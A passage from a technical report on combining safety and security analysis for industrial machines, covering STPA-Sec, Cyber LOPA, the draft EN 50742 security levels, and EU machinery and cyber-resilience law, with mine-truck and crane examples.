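The last row matters because Kivelä and colleagues allow a manufacturer to reduce only part of the risk and tell the user about the rest. The mine can then add its own protection or ask the manufacturer to reduce the risk further.

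In FMVEA, as in ordinary FMEA, the engineer looks at one component and one cause at a time and can therefore miss a longer chain of events. Kivelä and colleagues suggest adding fault trees that include attacks, or a method from the STPA family.

### Starting from unsafe commands

In STPA-Sec, the analyst first asks which commands could be dangerous and considers attackers only at the end. William Young and Nancy Leveson developed it as a security extension of the safety method STPA. According to Torkildson and Glomsrud, the analyst works through these steps:

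1. List the losses that nobody is prepared to accept, such as a death or a collision.
2. Identify the hazards, which in STPA are dangerous states of the whole system, and the constraints that should prevent them.
3. Draw the control structure, showing who sends commands to whom and what information comes back.
4. Look for unsafe control actions, meaning commands that are dangerous if somebody gives them, withholds them, or gives them too early, too late or with the wrong value.
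5. Look for the causes of each unsafe action, using security prompts such as tampered feedback or deliberate congestion of the feedback path.

The truck's "drive on" command is unsafe when a person is in the junction. The cause could be a dirty scanner, a forged message or a late report. Because the analyst lists unsafe commands before considering their causes, this command stays on the list even if the analyst overlooks one form of attack.

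Torkildson and Glomsrud found that the method was good at revealing interactions on a remotely operated model boat. In one example, no component has failed, but somebody sets the boat's route and launch position while the dock is refusing permission because other ships are leaving. The mine had the same kind of problem when its gate let people into a tunnel that the trucks treated as closed. An analyst who draws the gate, the trucks and their databases in one control structure has a good chance of finding that problem.

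The work grows quickly with the number of conditions, however, because the analyst goes through combinations of them for each command. Six yes-or-no conditions give 64 combinations and ten give 1,024. STPA also examines one command at a time, although a boat avoiding a collision may have to turn and slow down at the same time. Torkildson and Glomsrud worked around this by treating the speed command as a condition when they analysed the course command.

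STPA-Sec can also miss weaknesses that have no obvious connection with control, such as unencrypted stored data. When Torkildson and colleagues did the security analysis first, their diagram included data routes, such as a 4G connection, that were missing from the diagram they based on the control structure.

*Joint safety and security risk analysis in industrial cyber-physical systems* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats STPA-Sec as a security analysis built on a safety method. It calls methods "unified" only if they handle both safety and security with the same steps. One example is UFoI-E, in which every risk comes from an uncontrolled flow of information or energy. In UFoI-E's terms, the forged message is the flow of information and the moving truck is the flow of energy.

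### Two analyses with fixed exchange points

Merging the analyses has drawbacks. Torkildson and Glomsrud quote Eames and Moffett's 1999 warning that developers might understand the system less well afterwards and that a unified approach could hide the conflicts it was meant to resolve. *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* adds that a combined risk figure mixes risks that people judge by different standards. Safety engineers are cautious because lives are at stake, while security managers often weigh a risk against a possible benefit. The two groups can also disagree about a component such as a second scanner, which supports the safety argument but gives an attacker another device to target.

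The York framework keeps the teams separate and sets synchronisation points, at which each team has to give the other specific information. The teams first agree on a common vocabulary, then carry out their own analyses. They meet to link the results, and afterwards use the links to trace how a change on one side affects the other. In the mine, the synchronisation points might be:

- After the hazard analysis, the safety team tells the security team that the truck must receive a valid reply within 30 milliseconds and that a false "clear" could kill somebody.
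- After the threat analysis, the security team explains which attacks could produce that message.
- Before anyone fixes the design, both teams check the delay that authentication adds.
- During operation, the security team reports any new vulnerability in the radio within one working day.

A second part of the framework covers the people and procedures behind these exchanges. The teams have to justify claims such as "the analysts are competent" and "somebody has the authority to manage conflicts". Authority matters because even a perfect alert about the radio is useless if nobody on the night shift is allowed to stop the trucks.

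To show how the links might work, the York team took 27 requirements for software design from IEC 61508-3 and 21 security requirements from Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. They sorted the requirements into seven categories and linked the safety and security requirements within each category. For example, in the category for timing and resources, they linked "guaranteed maximum time" from the safety standard with "time stamps" and "priority of service" from the security standard.

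They then built the links into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each item depends on the items connected to it. A security specialist marks a class of security requirements as violated, and the software calculates the probability of violations in three groups of safety requirements: timing and resources, failure behaviour, and communication. If an intruder removed the priority of safety messages on the mine's radio network, the probability of a timing problem would rise, and the safety engineer would know to check the 30-millisecond timeout without understanding the radio's security design.

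The result can be no more reliable than the links, which came from expert judgement. The York team used grounded theory, a method from social science, to document its reasoning so that others could challenge it, but did not support the network's probabilities with data on failures or attacks. The network also does not represent time, so it cannot show how long a truck has been running with a violated requirement. The team worked from the text of two standards, not a real product, and acknowledged that a full evaluation would need an industrial project.

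### Attack probabilities in Cyber LOPA

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is a common way to decide how dependable a safety system in a process plant must be. For each event that could start an accident, the analyst multiplies its yearly frequency by the probability that all the layers of protection fail. The results add up to the expected number of accidents per year:

Expected accidents = Σ (frequency of the event × probability that every layer fails)

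If the total exceeds the tolerable frequency, the plant needs a safety system to close the gap. Engineers can multiply the probabilities of the separate layers only if the layers fail independently. Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020), in *Cyber LOPA*, pointed out that an attacker breaks this assumption. A plant's control system and safety system have separate sensors, valves and power supplies, but they often exchange data over a network. An attacker can therefore reach the safety system directly, or take over the control system first and cross from there. The probability that an attack disables the safety system is

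P(security failure) = a + bc − abc

where

- a is the probability that a direct attack on the safety system succeeds
- b is the probability that an attacker can cross from the control system to the safety system
- c is the probability that a direct attack on the control system succeeds

Tantawy and colleagues then worked out the highest probability of physical failure that the safety system may have:

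P(physical failure) ≤ [T − γ₁a − γ₂b(1 − a)] / [(1 − a)(γ₃ − γ₂b)]

T is the tolerable number of accidents per year. The other terms are

γ₁ = α₁ + α₂[c + d(1 − c)]
γ₂ = (α₁ + α₂)c
γ₃ = α₁ + α₂c

Here d is the probability of crossing from the safety system to the control system. α₁ is the yearly rate of accidents that would occur without a safety system if the control system failed only for physical reasons. α₂ is the rate of further accidents that a working control system would prevent but a hijacked one would not.

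Tantawy and colleagues use the example of a chemical reactor that could overflow and kill two or more people. The setup at Qatar University combines a simulated process with real control equipment. The tolerable rate is one accident in a million years. They assumed that the control system fails once in ten years and that a successful attack starts an accident sequence once in a hundred years. From attack trees, they estimated c at 0.033 and d at 0.28. These values gave an α₁ of 1.13 × 10⁻⁴ and an α₂ of 1.17 × 10⁻⁴.

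Ordinary LOPA requires a risk reduction factor of 113, so the safety system may fail at most once in 113 demands. If nobody could attack the safety system (a = b = 0), the factor would still rise to 117 because the control system remains vulnerable. Tantawy and colleagues chose a = 0.003 and b = 0.0426 for the design, which raised the required factor to 500. With these values, direct attacks account for 45 percent of the tolerable accidents and attacks through the control system for 32 percent, leaving 23 percent for hardware failures.

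They next assumed that an engineer produced a design with a factor of 600, in which a rose to 0.004 and b fell to 0.03. They put the new requirement at 643, although their parameters give about 650. The design fails on either figure, so they had the engineer improve it to 650, which leaves almost no margin.

Better hardware can therefore compensate for weak security only if a direct attack has no more than a 0.67 percent chance of success. Above that, attacks alone exceed the tolerable accident rate, however dependable the safety system is.

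### Can anyone predict the likelihood of an attack?

According to the introduction to the December 2025 draft of EN 50742, the probability that somebody will use a vulnerability maliciously "cannot be predicted", and an analyst can assess the risk only by its impact on functional safety. If this is right, analysts cannot obtain the probabilities that Cyber LOPA needs as inputs.

Tantawy and colleagues acknowledge that there are no agreed figures for the probability of attacks, as there are for hardware failures. They based their probabilities on their own attempts to break into the equipment and on a public database of vulnerabilities. They think a company could estimate the rate of insider attacks from the number of employees with access and their working hours, but that an accurate rate for internet attacks is impossible. For internet attacks, they suggest a probability distribution that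 accounts for how well known the company is and whether attacks are increasing in its country.

The uncertainty would matter less if the result changed slowly. Recalculating the reactor example with their formulas shows that it does not:

| Change to the chosen design | Required risk reduction factor |
|---|---|
| None | 500 |
| One attack in 1,000 years instead of 100 | About 450 |
| One attack in 10 years | Nearly 30,000 |
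| Direct attacks succeed 0.4 percent of the time instead of 0.3 percent | About 1,400 |
| Direct attacks succeed 0.5 percent of the time | No safety system is good enough |

In the process industry, SIL 2 covers risk reduction factors from 100 to 1,000 and SIL 3 from 1,000 to 10,000. A disagreement over whether one more attack in a thousand succeeds can therefore change the required SIL, and testing could not settle it. Tantawy and colleagues report milder effects, of about 15 to 80 percent, for a change of that size in the success rate. But those figures come from the slope of the curve, which gets steeper over the course of the change. Tantawy and colleagues advise designers to stay far from the limit.

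The draft is right that nobody can predict whether someone will try to attack a particular truck. But the chance that an attempt succeeds depends partly on the truck, and engineers can learn something about it by testing. If a skilled team fails to forge a message in two weeks, the mine has useful evidence, although another team with a new tool might succeed in a day. Cyber LOPA is most useful for showing how an attack can defeat two layers of protection at once and which route matters more, but the required risk reduction factor it produces is much less trustworthy.

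The draft goes too far in relying on impact alone. A scanner on a sealed cable and a scanner with an internet connection can cause the same death, but the second clearly needs attention first. Engineers have several substitutes for a probability, and each leaves something out:

| What the analyst estimates | At the junction | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's effort | Forging a message takes a stolen key and specialist equipment | Whether anybody wants to do it, and how soon a published tool will make it easy |
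| Exposure | Anyone within radio range can reach the link | How hard the attack is, and what insiders can do |
| Worst-case consequence | A person could die | Which of several deadly threats to deal with first |
| A range of attack rates | The requirement for one attack in 10, 100 or 1,000 years | A single answer to design for |

Sun and colleagues describe how to calculate an attacker's effort using attack-fault trees, which combine the causes of failures with the steps of an attack. Software can then estimate the time and money different attackers would need, though the estimates still depend on past attacks or expert opinion. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) presents a method for rating threats to car electronics, with default values taken from published attacks. The developers checked the method only against attacks that had succeeded, so they could find threats it underrated but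 not those it overrated.

For the mine, the consequence should decide whether a threat needs protection, and exposure and effort should decide which threats to tackle first. Kivelä and colleagues combine all three into one score. Keeping the separate scores lets a reviewer see that the contractor's forged message scored 36 mainly because of a grudge, while the intruder from the internet scored 32 mainly because of an open connection, which the mine can close.

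### How well do the methods compare?

Little evidence compares the methods. Nobody appears to have published a trial in which independent teams applied different joint methods to the same machine and compared the hazards they found, the hours they spent and how far they agreed.

The most direct comparison is still Torkildson and Glomsrud's study of the model boat from 2018. They used FMVEA, then STPA with STPA-Sec, and finally CHASSIS, a method based on diagrams of how people might use or misuse a system:

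| Method | What it mainly found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| FMVEA | Problems in a single component, such as a lost or jammed connection | Overlooks interactions |
| STPA with STPA-Sec | Interactions between components or people | Slow when there are many conditions |
| CHASSIS | Dangerous sequences, such as operating the boat before completing safety checks | Relies heavily on expert judgement |

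A team that analysed a boat with FMVEA, STPA and CHASSIS concluded that FMVEA could take less time but identified fewer hazards than the other two. The team spent 30 hours drawing the control structure for STPA and 27 hours filling in the main FMVEA table. It did not report how many hazards each method identified. It also used the methods one after another, so it knew the boat better each time. Torkildson and Glomsrud expected FMVEA and STPA to give more repeatable results than CHASSIS, but no second team repeated the analysis.

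Older surveys found many methods but little testing. Mashkoor, Egyed and Wille (2020), in *Model-driven Engineering of Safety and Security Systems*, examined 95 publications from 1992 to 2018 and found that no method clearly stood out. Seven used a method from the STPA family, and only four covered every stage of development. *Model based joint analysis of safety and security* (2023) reports that large case studies are missing and that researchers still poorly understand how safety and security interact. Most of the models it surveys combine tree diagrams, as does a newer model in *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025).

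Newer reviews have not filled the gap. Sun and colleagues assessed 19 methods against 12 criteria, such as whether a method uses diagrams or supports the whole life cycle. None of the criteria measures how many hazards a method finds or whether two analysts would agree. Sun and colleagues cite one comparison, in which UFoI-E and STPA-based methods were similarly complete and took similar effort. *From antagonisms to synergies* (2025), a review of 213 publications, found a sharp rise in research. Most of it concerns how security affects safety, and few studies examine the reverse or measures that help both.

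Frempong-Kore and colleagues applied HAZOP and bow-tie analysis to the same dam gate in 2026. A bow-tie diagram puts an unwanted event in the middle, with its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. They found that the two methods complemented each other, but they studied only one subsystem. HAZOP helped them identify what could go wrong and which safeguards mattered, but not estimate how likely an attack was. They concluded that an operator deciding where to spend a limited security budget would need a further, quantitative analysis.

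Agreement between analysts has had even less attention. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* gives an explicit decision rule to make ratings more consistent, but notes that other analysts may choose different levels. It does not measure consistency and leaves a study with independent teams for later.

Experiments on security analysis alone show that such studies are feasible. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared two ways of applying STRIDE with 45 students and found no significant difference in precision or productivity. In *Finding security threats that matter*, Tuma reports two industrial case studies that compared STRIDE with a version focused on the critical parts of a system. Participants found the same number of threats in a given time with either method, but those using the focused version found twice as many high-priority ones. A trial with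 the mine's trucks would therefore have to record how serious each hazard was, because a method could find more hazards, most of them minor, and still miss the false "tunnel clear" message.

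## What do European law and EN 50742 require of machine makers?

From 20 January 2027, anyone who sells a new machine in the European Union must protect its safety-related software, data and connections against accidental and deliberate alteration. The machine must also record changes to its safety software. The future standard EN 50742 explains how to meet these duties, but its final draft was still being voted on in October 2026. A second law, the Cyber Resilience Act, requires manufacturers to report attacks and fix vulnerabilities after the sale. These rules close much of the gap between safety and security for a single new machine, but less of it for machines that rely on each other's data and little of it for machines already in use.

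### Duties under the Machinery Regulation

Annex III of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the new Machinery Regulation, contains the essential health and safety requirements, which are mandatory. Section 1.1.9, "Protection against corruption", would have these consequences for the truck in the mine:

- Connecting another device, such as a technician's laptop or the control room's computer, must not lead to a hazardous situation.
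- The manufacturer must identify the software and data that the truck needs to meet the safety requirements, and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption.
- Hardware that gives access to this software, such as a maintenance port, needs the same protection.
- The truck must be able to show at any time which installed software it needs to operate safely.
- The truck must collect evidence of any intervention in its software and any change to its software or configuration.

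The last duty covers a technician's approved update as well as an intruder's change, as the Spanish trade publication Interempresas pointed out in its November 2026 article *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta*.

Section 1.2.1 of the Regulation requires control systems to withstand, where the circumstances and risks call for it, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. This goes further than the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, under which analysts need only consider such attempts. The section also requires a tracing log of interventions and of the safety software versions uploaded after the sale, which must run for five years after each upload. The log's only purpose is to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so this clause gives the mine no right to see it.

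A failed wireless connection must not lead to a hazardous situation, and section 1.2.6 applies the same rule whenever the network is interrupted or restored. A manufacturer whose trucks travel close together therefore cannot assume that it is safe to brake when the signal is lost.

The requirements depend heavily on how authorities interpret words such as "adequately" and "reasonably foreseeable". The Regulation does not define "third party", so it is unclear whether an employee who sabotages a truck counts as one. Section 1.1.9, however, covers intentional corruption whoever causes it. If the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet every objective, Annex III requires the manufacturer to come as close as possible.

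### Late changes and the state of the standard

The starting date is still 20 January 2027 in the consolidated text of 29 May 2026. The testing company Intertek also described that date as fixed after lawmakers agreed to change the rules on artificial intelligence (AI) in machinery.

That change came with the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. AI-powered machinery no longer has to meet the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act, according to the law firm Linklaters. Ståhl and Romani (2026) write in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that the Commission has until August 2028 to put equivalent safeguards into the Machinery Regulation. They give the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and leaves no record of why.

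The Regulation already deals with part of that problem. If the mine's scanner used machine learning with self-evolving behaviour to detect people, an outside body would have to assess it. If the truck is also designed to operate with some autonomy, data on its safety-related decisions must be kept for a year.

EN 50742 is running late. CENELEC circulated a draft in December 2025 and took comments until 27 February 2026. The revised text, FprEN 50742:2026, was in its final vote when IBF Solutions updated its article on 5 October. CENELEC had apparently not announced a result by early December. Even if the vote succeeds, the standard will give no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it in the *Official Journal*. With less than seven weeks left, manufacturers may have to begin compliance work without the standard and justify their own measures.

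The delay could affect the scanner's manufacturer more than the truck's. Annex I of the Regulation lists logic units for safety functions and devices that detect people. Manufacturers of these products may assess conformity themselves only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Without a cited standard on corruption, they may need an outside assessment.

### How the draft assigns a level of protection

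The details below come from the December 2025 draft, and the committee may have changed some of them since. The manufacturer begins with an ordinary risk assessment under ISO 12100. Because the draft assumes that vulnerabilities cannot create new hazards, any hazard missing from this assessment is likely to stay missing.

Next, the manufacturer identifies what needs protection, including safety software, data that could increase a hazard if somebody altered it, and every accessible interface that can affect safety. The draft defines a connection as any link that can exchange information, including a single wire, the power cable or a card reader. A simple drill with no possible connection does not need this analysis.

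The manufacturer also describes the security context, meaning the protection that the machine's surroundings provide, such as a locked control room. It then deals with vulnerabilities in a fixed order that resembles the one for hazards in ISO 12100:

1. Eliminate those that could lead to a hazardous situation, for example by disabling a port that only the developers needed.
2. Mitigate the ones that remain, for example by requiring a login.
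3. Tell the user what further protection is necessary, for example that the machine's internal network must not be connected to an untrusted one.

Each safety function then gets a safety-related security level (SRSL) from 0 to 3. The level depends on how severe the harm could be and on the attack potential, which the draft's informative Annex B derives from three factors:

- exposure, or how easily an attacker can reach the machine
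- attacker capability
- the window of opportunity, or how much time an attacker has

The manufacturer must ignore how likely the machine is to be targeted but considers how likely an attack is to succeed. The method therefore distinguishes between a sealed cable and an internet connection, even though the draft's introduction states that only the impact can be assessed.

The descriptions of the four levels amount to this table:

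| Attack potential | Irreversible harm | Reversible harm |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the safety system is completely isolated | SRSL 0 | SRSL 0 |
| Low: an attack needs very specific circumstances | SRSL 1 | SRSL 1 |
| Moderate: an attack is reasonably likely | SRSL 2 | SRSL 1 is allowed |
| Significant: an attack is highly likely | SRSL 3 | SRSL 2 is allowed |
| Critical: an attack is almost certain | SRSL 3 | SRSL 3 |

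These are minimum levels. SRSL 0 adds no specific measures, and the others require the following:

| Subject | SRSL 1 | SRSL 2 | SRSL 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, programs and devices that can intervene | Authenticate them | Same | Authenticate each one uniquely |
| Permission to intervene | Required | Same | Specific privileges, such as roles |
| Integrity of software and settings | Check at start-up | Also check periodically | Use cryptography for both checks |
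| Start-up process | Protect and check it | Same | Secure boot, for example with signed software |
| Messages | Verify integrity | Same | Use cryptography to reject altered or replayed messages |
| Input data | Reject values outside set limits | Also check format, type and meaning | Also check against the context and protocol |
| Origin of safety software | – | Verify at installation, for example with a signature | Verify with a cryptographic signature |
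| Physical tampering | Detect it, for example with a seal | Same | Same |

A countermeasure must not harm functional safety. The draft's example is the delay that encryption adds.

### A radio-controlled crane

Annex C of the draft uses a packaging machine and a radio-controlled loading crane as worked examples. IBF Solutions describes the annex but does not give its ratings, so the ratings here are illustrative.

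Suppose the crane is mounted on a lorry and lifts building materials on open sites. The operator wears a radio remote control. Technicians use a service port on the crane, and the manufacturer can change settings over a mobile modem. The things to protect include the crane's safety software, the table of permitted loads and the code that pairs the crane with its remote control.

| Safety function | Route of attack | Attack potential | Worst harm | Level |
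|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to lift an excessive load | The modem, reachable from the internet at any time | Significant | Death | SRSL 3 |
| Moving only when the operator commands it | The radio, within range and while the crane is in use | Moderate | Death | SRSL 2 |
| Limiting the speed of the support legs | The service port, which is behind an unlocked cover | Moderate | A bruised foot | SRSL 1 |
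| Stopping when somebody presses a hard-wired button | None | None | Death | SRSL 0 |

For the load limit, every technician needs a personal login with suitable privileges, and the crane must reject unsigned software. The manufacturer could reduce this work by fitting a switch that keeps the modem off until somebody at the crane turns it on. An attacker would then have a much shorter window of opportunity, and SRSL 2 might be enough.

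The radio link is rated SRSL 2, which requires the crane to authenticate the remote control and verify the integrity of its messages. But the draft accepts logical identifiers as a means of authentication and names no method for checking messages below SRSL 3. A link that sends a fixed identifier and a checksum could therefore appear to comply, although neither would prevent an attacker from forging commands. Trend Micro's tests in 2019 showed that cranes would act on forged commands.

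The draft also forbids connections that allow hazardous situations, so a careful designer would still notice the problem, but a less careful one could avoid cryptography by rating the attack potential as moderate instead of significant. The committee could fix this by requiring a message authentication code at SRSL 2 for every wireless command that can move a machine.

The table also treats each function separately, but the crane may use one controller for all of them. An attacker who enters through the modem might then change how the crane responds to the radio. The draft leaves guidance on such indirect attacks to Annex C. In the example, the manufacturer would have to separate the functions or apply SRSL 3 to the radio function as well.

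### Approach A or Approach B

The SRSL belongs to Approach A, which the committee wrote for manufacturers who do not use IEC 62443. Approach B relies on IEC 62443 and does not use the SRSL. The manufacturer must follow the development process in part 4-1, and the machine must meet a selection of requirements from part 3-3 for its safety functions:

| Foundational requirement | Capability level | Subjects covered |
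|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication | 2 | Logins for human users |
| Use control | 2 | Permissions, records of events and space to store them |
| System integrity | 2 | Protection of messages and software, input checks, a defined state after a failure |
| Data confidentiality | None | – |
| Restricted data flow | 1 | Division of the network into segments |
| Timely response to events | 1 | Access to the records |
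| Resource availability | 2 | Operation during a flood of traffic, limits on the resources that security functions use |

A similar list from part 4-2 applies to components. A component need not meet every item if the machine around it compensates, but its instructions must then explain what it lacks.

The draft allows both approaches equally, but they can give different results for the same crane. Approach B requires level 2 at most, however exposed the machine is. Level 2 does not require unique identities, so all the manufacturer's cranes could share one key. Under Approach A, a crane that needs SRSL 3 must authenticate each device uniquely.

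Approach B is stricter about how the manufacturer works, because it includes the eight practices of part 4-1. Approach A's clause on process contains little more than a flow chart of the risk assessment. Approach B also includes a measure against floods of network traffic. Approach A lists no such measure, so it relies more on the Regulation's general rule on network failures.

A manufacturer of simple, isolated machines has good reason to choose Approach A, since SRSL 0 requires no specific measures. The process in Approach B would be more useful for the mine's trucks, which need security support for years. Their manufacturer could add unique keys voluntarily.

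### What the machine has to record

The draft limits the log to changes in five things:

- safety settings
- the safety software built into a component
- the safety program written for the particular machine
- operator-panel settings that could create a hazard
- software that displays safety instructions

Each record must indicate the type of intervention and include a clock time or counter value so that events can be put in order. Deleting the log must also be recorded. The manufacturer must protect the log against tampering and explain how to read it. Each record must last at least five years, and the log may be stored outside the machine. If a digital record would cost too much for the risk it reduces, a broken seal can serve as evidence.

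A version number or checksum is enough to identify the software, and the log does not have to contain a copy of the program. An investigator might therefore learn that somebody changed the crane's load limiter in March, but not what the altered program did.

The log does not have to record interventions that change none of the listed data. The crane's log could therefore omit a hundred failed logins, which might be the only warning of an attack. It could also omit a forged radio command, since ordinary commands do not change the software. A log that met only this minimum could have stayed empty during the Maroochy sewage attack, which also relied on false commands. A log kept under Approach B may include more, because IEC 62443 has its own list of events.

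*Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), a paper from the machine-tool association CECIMO and three other manufacturers' associations, complains that the coming standards are too general about the log and that manufacturers do not know what evidence the authorities will expect.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act adds

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. It would normally apply to the truck, to the radio when its supplier sells it separately, and to the control-room software the mine buys. Its requirements cover security in general, so a vulnerability matters even if it can only expose the mine's production plans.

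Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced. A manufacturer who learns that somebody is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must notify the authorities in three stages:

1. an early warning within 24 hours
2. a fuller notification within 72 hours
3. a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available

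If the radio's supplier learns at nine on Monday morning that an intruder has used a flaw to stop trucks at another mine, its early warning is due by nine on Tuesday and a fuller notification by nine on Thursday. The supplier must also inform affected users, which gives the mine a chance to disconnect its own radios. The timetable for severe security incidents is similar, but allows a month for the final report.

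These duties also apply to products sold before the main part of the Act takes effect, so they cover many machines that EN 50742 will never apply to. They do not cover a flaw that a researcher has found but nobody has exploited.

The Cyber Resilience Act's main obligations start on 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. From then on, a manufacturer may not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities. It must also fix new ones throughout a support period that reflects how long people are likely to use the product, with a minimum of five years unless the product's expected life is shorter. A machine can easily last 20 years, so the truck's manufacturer may need to plan for much longer support. Every update to the truck's safety software would also create an entry in the log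 that the Machinery Regulation requires.

The first standard supporting the Act appeared on 18 November 2026 in two parts, which the Cypriot standards body CYS had listed as final drafts. EN 40000-1-1 covers vocabulary, and EN 40000-1-2 covers principles, risk management and activities over a product's life. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* describes the standard as a generic framework and reports that more than 30 others are in preparation. A crane manufacturer can use it to organise its security work, but it contains no rule on how a radio should authenticate a command.

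The two laws overlap where an attack could injure somebody:

| Event | Machinery Regulation | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder forges a "tunnel clear" message | Applies | Applies |
| A technician accidentally loads the wrong braking settings | Applies | Mostly outside its concern |
| An intruder copies the mine's production plan | Does not apply | Applies |
| A researcher finds a flaw three years after the sale | No general duty to fix it | The manufacturer must deal with it during the support period |

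According to the preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act, meeting the Act's requirements can make it easier to comply with sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 of the machinery rules, but the manufacturer has to demonstrate this. A crane that follows EN 50742 may still not comply with the Act, for instance because neither approach in the draft standard requires the manufacturer to keep data confidential.

### Tractors and earth-moving machines

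ISO 24882 covers the security of agricultural machinery, tractors and earth-moving machines. These products often work in groups, and a standard written for them can address situations that EN 50742 treats only in general terms, such as an implement that sends commands to the tractor pulling it. But an ISO standard gives no presumption of conformity in Europe unless it also becomes a harmonised standard.

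These machines also fall under different laws. An excavator or a mine loader falls under the Machinery Regulation. A farm tractor generally does not, because it has its own type-approval law, but machinery mounted on the tractor does. If a false message from a mounted implement made the tractor accelerate, the incident would involve two products covered by different safety laws. A shared security standard could help their manufacturers agree on what each must check, even without legal status in Europe.

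### Cost and timing

Manufacturers mainly object to having to comply twice. CECIMO and the other associations asked the Commission to postpone sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1(f) until 11 December 2027, when the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act begin. Under the current dates, a manufacturer has to adapt its machines for January 2027 and review the same security measures again less than eleven months later.

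The associations put the cost of compliance at more than €1 million for each platform architecture, meaning a technical design that several products share:

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Working out which standards apply | €20,000 |
| Training | €30,000 |
| Gap analysis | €20,000 |
| Risk analysis | €60,000 |
| Revisions by six full-time staff over two years | €1,200,000 |
| Total | €1,330,000 |

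Staff for the revisions account for 90 percent of the total, so the estimate depends almost entirely on whether a company needs six people for two years. The associations also point out that a machine may contain more than 100 digital components, each of which needs a list of its software and a process for handling vulnerabilities.

The paper estimates that duplicated requirements will add €5 million in costs for some manufacturers, but it also describes 70 percent of "these costs" as generic and unavoidable. If that share applies to the €5 million, a postponement could save at most €1.5 million. The figures come from members of associations that were campaigning for a delay, and the paper does not state how many companies supplied them.

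The complaint about timing is stronger, because manufacturers have had the text of the Regulation since June 2023 but still lack a harmonised standard on corruption. Companies that interpret "adequately protected" differently could build machines that differ in safety and cost. In February 2026, CEMA (2026), which represents farm-machinery manufacturers, raised a separate objection to a proposal that would give every affected sector except machinery two years to introduce electronic declarations of conformity.

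The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed any postponement. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that ETUC argued manufacturers had long known about the hazards of remote access. ETUC also thought that companies that had not prepared since the new rules were announced would not use extra time well.

A delay would have let manufacturers sell machines for another year without a specific duty to protect them against corruption, and some of those machines would still be in use in the 2040s. A better compromise would have been to keep the date for basic duties, such as authenticating remote connections, and postpone only the detailed log requirements until authorities had explained what they wanted.

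### What the new rules leave out

These requirements are a substantial improvement for new trucks sold in Europe. The manufacturer must now address who else can send commands to the brakes, as well as show that the stopping function meets SIL 3. The SRSL also ties the strength of the protection to a particular safety function, which neither IEC 62061 nor IEC 62443 does.

The draft's scope ends at the machine's interfaces and excludes external systems and services. In the earlier example of the closed tunnel, the attacker altered database entries, not the trucks. A truck could authenticate the database and still receive a false entry. SRSL 3 would not necessarily help, because cryptography shows only that the message came from the database and was not altered in transit.

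The Cyber Resilience Act covers part of this area, including remote data processing that a manufacturer provides and its product needs for one of its functions, such as a cloud service for the trucks. If the mine buys the database as a finished product, the database's supplier also has duties under the Act. But if the mine's own staff wrote the database for internal use, neither the truck's manufacturer nor a software supplier is responsible for its security under the Act.

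The draft also does not address the user's role. A manufacturer can comply by telling the mine to keep the truck's network separate from untrusted ones, but EN 50742 does not require the mine to do so. This matters most for vulnerabilities the manufacturer could neither eliminate nor mitigate, because the user's precautions are then the only protection.

Older machines are also a problem. EN 50742 will not apply to machines installed before its publication. The Machinery Regulation can apply to an older machine after a "substantial modification", but the definition suits guards and brakes better than networks. The change must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk, and it must also require either new protective devices that involve altering the safety control system or measures to keep the machine stable and strong. If the mine fits a modem to a ten-year-old truck, the risk of an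 attack rises, but the truck may need only a firewall and a better password. The mine could then argue that it has not made a substantial modification, and the truck could keep working beside new ones that have to meet the stricter rules.

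## Who assures the safety of products from several makers working together?

Often nobody assures the safety of the combined system. Each maker shows that its own machine is safe under certain conditions, and the company that brings the machines together has to find out whether they meet each other's conditions. Researchers have proposed letting the machines do part of this check while they work. This can catch many faults and mismatches, but an attacker who controls one machine can defeat the check unless the others have an independent way to verify what that machine reports.

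### Two vehicles that both comply

Suppose a truck enters a loading bay in the mine where another maker's loader is working. Dust blocks the truck's scanner, so the truck relies on the position the loader sends by radio and stops six metres short of it. The loader may be reversing towards the truck at 2 metres per second.

The truck's maker assumed that the position would be accurate to within 1 metre and no more than half a second old. The loader's maker provides the position only for a map in the control room, where larger errors and slower updates are acceptable. With illustrative figures, the mismatch looks like this:

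| | What the truck's maker assumed | What the loader provides |
|---|---|---|
| Position error | Up to 1 m | Up to 3 m |
| Age of the data | Up to 0.5 s | Up to 2 s |
| Distance the loader reverses in that time | 1 m | 4 m |
| Largest gap between reported and real position | 2 m | 7 m |
| What remains of the 6 m clearance | 4 m | Nothing |

The loader can back into the truck while both vehicles work as their makers intended. The truck's safety file contains the assumption about accuracy but no evidence for it, because the evidence would have to come from the loader's maker. The assumption is missing from the loader's file, since its maker never expected another machine to brake based on map data. An assessor who certifies the vehicles one at a time could approve both files.

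Better accuracy would solve this problem but would not protect against false data. If an attacker shifts the reported position by 20 metres, far more than the error the truck's maker allowed for, the truck drives into the loader.

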